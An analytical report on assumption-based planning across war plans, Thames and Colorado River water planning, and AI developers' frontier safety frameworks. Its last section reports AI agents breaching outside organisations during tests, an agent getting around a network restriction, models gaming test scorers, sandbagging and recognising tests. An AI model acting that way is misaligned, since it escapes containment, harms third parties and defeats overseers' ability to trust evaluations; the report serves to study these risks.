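Anyone who studies these cases knows which warnings turned out to be right. Shlaim criticises the Agranat Commission for relying on this hindsight, dwelling on the signs that had pointed to an attack and paying too little attention to the many that had pointed the other way. In the spring of 1973, the Israeli army had prepared for an attack that military intelligence correctly thought unlikely. The attack did not come, so an officer who remembered that alert had a fair reason to doubt the next one.

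The British assumption also looked better at the time than it does now. In August 1934, more than two years after the Cabinet dropped the rule, the Evening Post's *Not for Ten Years* (1934) reported that David Lloyd George was willing to guarantee that there would be no major war for another ten years, but one began five years later. He had led Britain through most of the second half of the First World War, and his government had adopted the rule. RAND likewise judged the assumptions about Iraq "not unreasonable", and faulted officials for failing to challenge them or prepare for anything else.

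Studying only disasters also hides false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 war plans failed and somebody had warned about the crucial assumption in 9 of those 10, but that there were also warnings about 45 of the 90 plans that worked. A historian who reads only about the failures will conclude that leaders should listen to warnings. Across all 100 plans, 17 percent of those with a warning failed, compared with about 2 percent of the others. The warnings are therefore informative, but five out of six are false alarms, and leaders who abandoned a plan whenever someone objected would abandon many good ones. It makes more sense to respond to a warning with a hedge that uses few resources.

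Some of the assumptions that worried planners of the Iraq war did hold. Officials prepared for more than a million people to flee their homes, for widespread hunger, and for Saddam Hussein to set fire to the oil fields. According to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (2004), the Pentagon's policy chief, Douglas Feith, later defended the planning by pointing out that none of this had happened. American forces had taken special precautions over the oil fields, which may have helped, though we can't know what Saddam would have done without them. The relief supplies were largely unnecessary because the war was short and left supply networks mostly intact.

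This relief work shows that the same government could hedge well when it wanted to. From the autumn of 2002, an interagency team worked with international organisations and charities on detailed plans for several scenarios. Nobody had to challenge the case for war or ask Rumsfeld for another division to stockpile food. Planners may have hedged against the failures that were easiest to discuss, since RAND suggests that officials may have seen doubts about the scale of the occupation as attempts to obstruct the war.

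Britain's radar is a clearer example of a hedge that worked. In 1935, British scientists showed that radio waves could detect aircraft, and the government began building a chain of radar stations along the coast. In the summer of 1940, these stations helped the air force find German bombers and send fighters to meet them. Gibbs writes that British pre-war plans were "totally unrelated" to the German conquest of Western Europe. The Germans could now attack from airfields in France, which the plans had not allowed for, but radar was useful wherever the bombers came from. The government had also started work on radar more than four years before the war, without waiting to be sure that war would come. Radar would have achieved little without enough fighters and pilots, so the credit belongs to air defence as a whole.

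It is harder to say what a better plan would have achieved in the cases that went wrong. Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, asked whether conditions in Iraq made the insurgency inevitable. He found that American mistakes, including sending too few troops and disbanding the Iraqi army, made existing problems much worse. That falls short of saying that good planning would have prevented the insurgency, and Desert Crossing suggests that even 400,000 troops might not have been enough. RAND thought the situation would very probably have been more manageable, but acknowledged that nobody can prove it.

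### What the methods could have changed

Dewar values his method most for finding overlooked assumptions, but that step would probably have helped least in these cases. The British Cabinet had announced its assumption, Israeli intelligence had a name for its own, and the American planners had put theirs on a slide. This pattern may partly reflect the evidence, since an inquiry can most easily blame an assumption that somebody wrote down. The method's later steps could have helped more, but each needed something that a planning method can't provide.

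| Case | What the method could have added | What it would still have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1919–1932 | A fixed date for the earliest plausible war, and start dates for rearmament counted back from it | Money for arms factories when there was no obvious enemy |
| Israel, 1973 | A list of ways Egypt could attack without the aircraft, with signposts for each | A second group of analysts, and protection for officers who disagreed |
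| Iraq, 2003 | A plan for a country without working police | More troops, and someone able to stop leaders from cancelling the reinforcements early |

The method would have had its best chance in the British case. Counting back from a fixed date is simple, and the service chiefs were already looking for an argument against the rule. But the Treasury could have accepted the calculation and still refused to pay. Gibbs adds that ministers and the service chiefs held very similar views on grand strategy in the 1930s, so the chiefs might not have pressed their case hard.

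In Israel, a written list of ways to attack might have weakened the conception before 1973. It would not have helped the reprimanded officer, because he had already done what the method requires. He needed a way to reach someone outside the directorate and a government willing to hear from more than one source.

The method would have added least in Iraq. A red team had tested the plan and reported to the commander, and there were conditions for sending more troops. But Rumsfeld and Franks could still set those conditions aside without explaining why they no longer mattered. This would have been harder if leaders had been required to hear from the staff who designed a hedge, and then give written reasons, before cancelling it. Only the president could have imposed such a rule on his defence secretary.

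Leaders can revise their assumptions openly, as the White House did in January 2007 when it published a review of its Iraq strategy with a slide comparing old and new assumptions. Outside the Beltway's *Highlights of the Iraq Strategy Review Slideshow* quotes an old assumption that political progress would help to calm the insurgency. In the new version, political and economic progress were unlikely without a basic level of security, a problem McKiernan's staff had raised almost four years earlier. The blogger preferred the old version as a starting point, but the slide let people outside the government see what had changed.

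## What does the record in water and flood planning add?

Water and flood planners have left better evidence than the armed forces. They usually publish their plans, and outsiders can check their measurements of things like river flow and sea level. Some also commit to reviewing their plans on fixed dates, so anyone can see when a deadline has moved. As in defence, though, nobody can see how a different plan would have done, and many of the floods and droughts these planners worry about are still decades away.

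### Fixed heights, movable dates

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners in 2012. The plan covers tidal flooding in London and the rest of the estuary to 2100 and beyond. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of what had changed in the plan's first ten years, reports that the defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes.

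The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in east London, keeps out the highest tides. Its operators close it when water would otherwise come over the walls upstream. As the sea rises, they will have to close it more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and for ships to pass. The Environment Agency has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Higher walls upstream would let the operators leave the gates open on more tides, so the agency needs to raise those walls before closures reach the limit.

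The planners decided in advance how high the walls should be at each stage, but left the dates open. If the sea rises faster than they projected, they build the same walls sooner. At each review, they only have to decide when each job is due, unless projections have changed enough to require a different approach.

The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of barrier closures. It checks them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. For one assumption, about the agency's own forecasts, the planners wrote down how they would check it and what they would do if it failed. They assumed that by 2040 every high-tide forecast would be accurate to within 0.2 metres. Poor forecasts cause unnecessary closures, and if forecasts are not that accurate by then, the walls upstream may have to be raised earlier.

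The plan also includes a shaping action. The operators sometimes close the barrier to reduce river flooding in west London. The planners want to phase this out by 2035, which would keep the number of closures below the limit for longer.

### Why London's walls have to rise sooner

The first full review did change the timing of some actions. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the old and new deadlines:

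| Action | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The 15-year change upstream did not come from an indicator crossing a threshold. Sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, close to what the original planners had projected. Barrier closures had not increased significantly. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but only eight years since it opened in 1982 had more than five closures.

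The planners had changed their assumptions about the future, adopting the highest sea-level scenario in the UK's 2018 climate projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. They had also raised their estimate of how high ordinary spring tides already are. The Environment Agency expected these two changes to bring the upstream deadline forward. When it announced the new date, it gave accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models as the reasons.

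If the planners had waited for a clear increase in closures, the deadline would still be 2065. The scheduled review let them respond to new science before the change showed up in their own records. It also gave them more discretion than a fixed trigger would have. Someone who thinks the highest scenario is too pessimistic can reasonably argue that the walls could wait. The agency has answered in print that it should be more cautious where a flood could be extreme or would threaten very valuable property, as in London.

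Two other changes came from better estimates of lead time. The agency now allows 30 years between choosing a new barrier and having it in operation, instead of 20. It also found that planning the downstream defences would take 10 to 15 years instead of 5. The deadline for those defences is still 2040, but planning now has to start between 2025 and 2030 at the latest, instead of 2035.

The agency did miss one of its targets, to maintain at least 98 percent of the defences in the required condition. The figure had fallen from 98.6 percent to 97.5 percent in about five years. The agency maintains only 12 percent of the defences itself, or 39 percent by length. In London, an 1879 law lets it make repairs that an owner has neglected and recover the cost. Elsewhere in the estuary, it has no specific power to make owners do the work.

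### The Colorado River in 23,508 futures

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the American Southwest. Under a 1922 compact, the four Upper Basin states are together entitled to 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), and the three Lower Basin states to the same amount. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. The compact relied on an estimate that the river had carried about 18 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 1921, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*. The bureau is the federal agency that manages the river's main reservoirs. If the average flow is 15 million, the states and Mexico have rights to 1.5 million more than the river carries.

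In 2010, the bureau and the seven states began a study of how the river could meet their needs over the next 50 years. RAND first ran a trial of robust decision making, and the bureau adopted the method for the main study. Analysts combined streamflow records, evidence of ancient droughts and climate projections with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. The combinations produced 23,508 futures, which the analysts simulated month by month to 2060 in the bureau's model of the river.

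They concentrated on two goals. One was for the Upper Basin to let at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow downstream, averaged over ten years. The other was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the Lower Basin, above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

The Lower Basin was in danger if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Lempert (2016) notes in the slides *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* that other uncertainties mattered less. Both conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so existing management could fail even if the climate stayed within its past range. If temperatures rose by at least 2°F, the danger remained even with slightly more rain and snow than in the past, so planners who watched only precipitation could miss the problem.

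The analysts then tested plans that changed as conditions did. Each year, a simulated manager checked the river's flow over the previous five years and the levels of its two main reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell. If these fell below set thresholds, the manager took the next action on a list that ranked conservation, water reuse, desalination and other options by cost-effectiveness.

The study compared four such lists. In futures where the river's flow declined, the two that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A third, which put more weight on the environment, cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well. The fourth was shorter and contained only the actions that most of the groups involved could accept, which limited both its cost and how much it could help.

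A follow-up study by Bloom, published by RAND in 2015, found that earlier triggers reduced the number of futures in which the plan failed but could lead to much higher spending. Bloom also modelled how a planner would learn from the river's flows. In one example, the planner starts in 2012 with a 25 percent chance that supply will decline severely, a 50 percent chance that it will decline less, and a 25 percent chance that it won't decline. Flows stay near normal until 2020, then fall. By 2040, she has ruled out the mild futures but still isn't sure how severe the decline is, so she has to choose between large and very large investments without knowing which she needs.

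Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline was about 30 percent or more, everything the main study had considered would probably be insufficient. The states would then need more radical measures, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

### A warning without an agreement

The states later developed some of the low-regret options, those that looked worthwhile in most futures. But water use has exceeded the river's inflow in most years since 2000. In the summer of 2026, combined storage in Lake Powell and Lake Mead fell to its lowest level since May 1957, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). The rules for sharing shortages expire at the end of 2026, and the seven states missed a February deadline to agree on new ones.

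On 21 August, the US Department of the Interior imposed its own framework. National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) reports that the Lower Basin must cut its use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028. Arizona must provide about 61 percent of that cut, although it normally receives only 37 percent of the Lower Basin's water. But Nevada sued first, on 24 August, arguing among other things that the department had misapplied the law and considered too few alternatives.

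The department used the method in a binding federal decision, whereas the Air Force's weapons study had only been a proof of concept. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), part of the draft assessment, officials judged each option by how often it met its goals across a wide range of flows, and by the conditions in which it would probably fail. For the final version, they ran each option through 400 possible sequences of flow (Callihan, *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*, 2026). Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025) explains that these sequences were meant to reveal dangerous conditions. The bureau also provided a web tool that let outsiders test their own ideas.

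In a coalition's comments on the draft, Audubon (2026) praised the bureau for no longer assuming that the river would soon recover. But according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026), some experts and water managers thought the proposed cuts were too small in some scenarios and the flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity caused by climate change. The bureau had tested a wide range of flows, but the critics still disagreed about where that range should end and how much protection was enough.

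The harder question was who should go without water. The new framework allows mandatory cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year in the Lower Basin, but asks the Upper Basin only for voluntary savings of up to 200,000. Many people expect Arizona to sue on the grounds that the Upper Basin is not letting enough water flow downstream. The 2012 study had measured how often that flow would fall below 7.5 million acre-feet a year, so the states knew years in advance when this dispute might arise, but they still hadn't agreed what to do about it.

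The study may still have helped, since the reservoirs might be even lower without it. It is strong evidence that the method can identify a real weakness early, but it does little to show that identifying one is enough to make rival governments act.

The framework is also less automatic than the plans in the study. It sets wide limits, such as 5 to 12 million acre-feet a year for releases from Lake Powell, and the department expects to choose values within them every two years until 2036. This lets officials respond to the weather, but the states could dispute each new choice.

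### Do people choose better with scenarios?

Lempert recalls someone at a public meeting asking the planning director of Southern California's Metropolitan Water District whether he trusted the climate models his agency was using. The director said he didn't necessarily trust the models but did trust the agency's contingency plans. Robust decision making is meant to encourage this attitude, though his confidence in the plans doesn't show that they would work.

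*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that tested part of this more directly. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and an uncertain future. They all used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options. One version of the tool presented the future as scenarios and the other as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a strategy that did well across the full range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

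This is good evidence that how analysts present uncertainty can change what people choose, but it doesn't establish that the choices were better. Suppose one fishing policy earns 100 in normal conditions and 20 in bad ones, while a more cautious policy earns 80 and 60. The cautious policy has the higher average only if bad conditions are more than one-third likely. If they are much rarer, scenarios could lead people to give up too much for safety, unless a result of 20 would destroy the fishery. Lempert helped develop the method, so replication by other researchers would be valuable.

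Evidence from the wider field of scenario planning is thin. Phadnis et al. (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, and all three used students. Two of them tested whether scenarios change people's confidence and reached opposite conclusions. Surveying water managers before and after a workshop would at least involve people who make these decisions. But a manager may say a workshop was useful and return to an office that plans as it did before, so researchers would also need to follow what she does later.

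### Mostly demonstrations

Researchers have published many applications of these methods, but few come from organisations making a decision. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021), in *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, reviewed 37 infrastructure cases from 2010 to early 2020. About three-quarters concerned water, and roughly half used robust decision making. About 80 percent of the 37 cases were demonstrations, experiments or exploratory research. In the rest, somebody had carried out the plan or commissioned the work for a particular decision-maker.

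The true share of practical use may be higher. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich did not check whether any of the demonstrations later influenced a decision. They also searched only for documents in English, though Dutch planners use these methods a lot. A water company that uses a method privately has little reason to write an academic paper about it.

Several barriers limit the use of these methods in water and flood planning. The methods take so much time and skill that analysts usually apply them on behalf of decision-makers, who may not fully understand the results. Most organisations also have established ways of proposing and approving projects, and few of the studies reviewed tried to fit in with them. None considered how an organisation's goals and culture might rule out some of its options, so an analyst could recommend a plan that looks robust in the model but that no manager could approve.

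Nearly all the studies included uncertainty about environmental change, but only about 3 percent of the documents included uncertainty about policy. This is a serious omission, given what happened on the Colorado. A model in which every state accepts its share of the cuts will make a plan look more reliable than it is. Analysts could include futures in which negotiations fail, a court suspends the rules for two years, or one state refuses to take part.

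In *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) write that practical uptake of these methods "remains limited", partly because nobody had collected the available tools and guidance in one place. They catalogued 16 tools and 28 guides, games and other resources. None of the tools requires advanced programming, but only five of the resources offer in-depth technical guidance, and many introduce the ideas without explaining how to carry out the analysis.

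Better guidance would help an organisation that wants to use the methods but doesn't know how more than one whose approval process has no place for the results. By 2015, an alliance of ten large American water utilities was recommending such methods as best practice, so water planners had probably heard of them. This suggests that poor organisational fit is now a larger barrier than lack of guidance, at least in water, though neither review compared the two.

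Researchers still need a fair comparison between methods. The Colorado study tested its four lists of actions against the same futures, but it used a single method throughout. *The Battle of the Water Futures* (2025) describes a competition in which teams use different approaches to plan the same national water network under deep uncertainty. The competition could provide a fair comparison, although it can't reproduce the politics of a real river. The organisers want the task to serve as a benchmark for later work.

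### What other fields can copy

Signposts are easier to use on the Thames partly because the sea level rises slowly. At 3.6 millimetres a year, it rises only 18 millimetres between five-yearly checks, which is little compared with the height of a flood wall. A key quantity that doubled every year would be 32 times as large by the next check. Planners in a fast-moving field would need much more frequent reviews, or a rule that certain events trigger an immediate review.

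It also helps that people broadly agree on the measurements. London can measure the sea level, which doesn't respond to the city's plans, whereas an enemy might hide its actions or change them when it learns of a plan. But the states on the Colorado could also read the same reservoir levels, and they still disagreed about who should act on them.

The third advantage is that one body is in charge. The Environment Agency relies on many other owners to maintain the walls, but it runs the reviews and publishes the deadlines for the whole estuary. It also has an easier job than the Department of the Interior, because a higher wall in one part of London rarely harms another part, whereas Arizona and California compete for the same water.

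Planners without these advantages can still copy some of what worked. They can review their lead times whenever they review their signposts, since the Thames planners found that one lead time was two to three times as long as they had thought. Where several parties must act together, they can agree on the response and who will pay for it before a shortage occurs. They can also decide what will happen if they miss the deadline for a later agreement, so that no party gains by delaying.

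## Which assumptions do AI safety frameworks depend on, and which have already failed?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have also written plans with triggers, called frontier safety frameworks. Under these published policies, a developer tests its models and has to add safeguards or stop when one reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability named in the policy. Planners on the Thames check a slowly rising sea every five years, while AI developers have to check every few months for abilities that no gauge records, with rivals trying to overtake them.

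### If-then commitments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave an early account of AI safety frameworks in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted each developer to state how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. METR thought widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

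Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, set out the general form of if-then commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delaying its work if they aren't ready. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that help from it. It would also have to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could undo its training to refuse such requests. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even store it.

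In assumption-based planning, the threshold is a trigger and the safeguards are the prepared action. The commitment doesn't depend on a forecast, so people can support it whether they expect the dangerous ability next year or never. Those who think it will never arrive expect the developer to pay for little more than the tests.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, 11 other companies have followed, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

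### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, defines two levels of model capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides.

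This is looser than the version it replaced. Under the earlier version, OpenAI could not develop a model further if it still scored "critical" after safeguards, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer. The 2025 version also lets the company change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

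Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It covers four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and AI that automates research, including research on AI.

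The two lists differ most for automated research. Anthropic recommends that every developer at that threshold make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use or steal the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is more modest. It will fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour, and publish the results with an outside review. It says it can't, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

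Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and an independent trust must approve the report too.

Google DeepMind (2025) has a similar framework and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026, it added another kind of level in certain domains.

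### Five assumptions

These policies differ in detail but share at least five assumptions. Each passes the negation test, because the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption were false.

1. Tests can measure the ability in question. Otherwise the developer can't tell when a model has reached the threshold.
2. A model under test stays inside the test. Otherwise the testing can do harm.
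3. What a model does and writes in tests shows what it will do in use. Otherwise a dangerous model can pass.
4. A developer will stop when its rivals do not. Otherwise the promise to add safeguards or stop loses its second half.
5. Developers can build safeguards before the next threshold. Otherwise stopping is the only option left.

The fourth assumption supports the others, because a developer that can't trust its tests or finish its safeguards is supposed to stop.

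### Can tests find the threshold?

In his 2024 primer, Karnofsky described several ways to test whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model, give others only ordinary resources, and compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run it, since it would involve making and releasing weapons. Researchers can instead set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive. They can also let novices consult a human expert, then test whether a model answers the same questions as well as the expert did. At the time, most researchers used even simpler tests, in which they asked the model questions about chemistry or biology.

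A simple question-and-answer test is useful while models fail it, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model could replace one, since answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out the dangerous ability, and can't use it to confirm the ability either.

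In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards against its models being stolen or helping someone build weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky, who had joined the company in January 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even though it had paid for a randomised trial. He now thought he had been wrong to imagine a single threshold that a model would clearly cross.

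General ability is no easier to measure. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes about half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been below it under one scoring method and above it under the other two. If task horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress.

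A developer can allow for such errors by leaving a buffer and acting when a model comes near the threshold. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, measured by how far the model could be scaled up. In 2024, Anthropic dropped that number, admitting that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. The same update raised the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 70 percent in three months and by about 180 percent in six, so less frequent testing calls for a larger buffer.

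Some thresholds are also hard to define. Anthropic added one for AI research in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. It is now met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency is multiplied by 9 in a normal year, and would be multiplied by 81 at twice the rate. As with sea level rise, an acceleration takes time to detect, though Anthropic can also act if it only expects one.

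The July 2026 version adds that the threshold isn't crossed if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic argues that the trend might then continue. But if the other factors later eased, progress could jump when AI was already doing much of the research. Planners would do better to watch AI's contribution as a separate signpost, even if it triggers nothing by itself.

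On this evidence, the first assumption has partly failed. Tests can still show that a weak model lacks an ability, but they can't reliably show when a strong one has acquired it.

### What if the model leaves the test?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that can take actions on a computer, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. The second assumption had therefore failed at two leading developers.

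A framework that measures hacking ability has to give models a chance to hack. Developers can learn more from a more realistic test, but the model could also do more harm if the test has a containment flaw. Testing for danger can therefore create danger, much as a hedge can provoke an attack.

The warning also came late. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had likely carried it out. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. If the victim of an attack sees the signpost before the developer does, the developer has no time to prevent the attack.

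Developers normally tie their thresholds to measurements of their own models, but a rival's accident can reveal a weakness they share and could, in principle, have been a better signpost. If Anthropic had found and published its first incident in April, OpenAI would have had at least two months to check its own tests for similar flaws.

Neither framework's levels fit this kind of failure well. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers acts that make a later global catastrophe much more likely, so a break-in at another company would not normally meet it. OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, but the immediate problem was where the model had acted. A developer could therefore classify every model correctly and still have no response prepared for an escape.

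### What does a passed test show?

A model may also behave well in tests and badly in use, sometimes only because it handles far more tasks in use. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

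More tests would help with this problem, but much less if the model can recognise them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has harmful tendencies. Suppose also that a safe model always passes, while a harmful one passes 90 percent of the time because it can usually tell when it is being tested. A pass would lower the chance that the model is harmful only from 10 percent to about 9 percent. Repeating tests that the model recognises in the same way would add almost nothing.

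This assumption is explicit, and both Anthropic and OpenAI regard it as vulnerable. Anthropic writes that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, among the risks that are poorly understood or lack adequate tests.

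They can also read what a model writes while it works through a problem, which can help them work out its aim. METR investigated the behaviour and reasoning of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. An investigator who had only a list of the computers the agents entered could hardly have told which aim was the main one.

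But METR was explaining an attack that had already happened. Written reasoning prevents harm only if a person or another AI system reads it in time and can stop the work. If a developer trains a model until its written reasoning contains nothing alarming, the model may continue the same behaviour without revealing it there. The evidence here shows that a passed test should count for less as models become better at recognising tests, but not that the third assumption has failed in general.

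### Will a developer stop alone?

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, announced on 24 February, dropped this language (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

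This argument depends on how likely a rival is to stop too and how dangerous the race is, as an invented example shows. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally advanced. If both continue, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. If only the careful one stops, the careless one takes the lead and the chance rises to 3 percent. If both stop until safeguards are ready, it falls to 0.5 percent. Let q be the chance that the careless developer follows if the careful developer stops first, perhaps because a government makes it. The risk from stopping first is then 3 − 2.5q percent, which is below 2 percent only if q is above 40 percent. If the race is more dangerous, and the risk when both continue is 2.75 percent, q only has to be above 10 percent.

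People who disagree about the policy mostly disagree about these two quantities. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also expects governments to see a pause as a false alarm while nobody can show that the risk is high. Williams and Freund write that a pause would have been a credible signal and could have spurred action. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep.

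The old promise had exceptions too. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But many people had understood the promise as binding. One reader wrote in a reply on the forum LessWrong, where Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also appeared, that Anthropic employees had told them it was binding more than a dozen times. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, asks how much the company had benefited from people acting on that belief.

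Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models that have reached its threshold for automated research or soon will. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. In that case, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when a pause would be hardest and might be most needed. Anthropic has stated in the policy since April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other cases.

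The rewrite therefore changed Anthropic's default requirements. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start with strong ones and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI did stop some of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and OpenAI later wrote that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also stopped some high-risk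 training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

In September, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The announcement came after an agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

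These pauses are evidence that a developer can stop without waiting for everyone else, but they don't test the harder part of the assumption. The August pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI had also just had a public accident, which gave it legal and commercial reasons to be careful. A year-long pause by a developer that hadn't had an accident, while its rivals continued, would be much stronger evidence.

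### Seven months between thresholds

In April 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high". OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level 17 months later, on 1 September 2026. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity about seven months before that, on 5 February. It applied the High label as a precaution, so the true gap between the two levels may have been shorter.

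Safeguards can take longer than that to build. Anthropic committed to its next level of protection in September 2023, described its plans in October 2024, and switched the protections on in May 2025, seven months after describing the plans and 20 months after making the commitment. If a developer's safeguards took 20 months to build and its models reached two thresholds seven months apart, then to have the second threshold's safeguards ready in time, it would have to start work on them 13 months before a model reached the first threshold.

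The next requirements may be much harder to meet. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the company's higher thresholds within two years. People generally understood the company's old policy to require protecting its model weights from state-backed thieves by then. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without stopping development or slowing it almost to a stop. He also quoted a RAND study on protecting model weights, which found its highest level of security "currently not possible".

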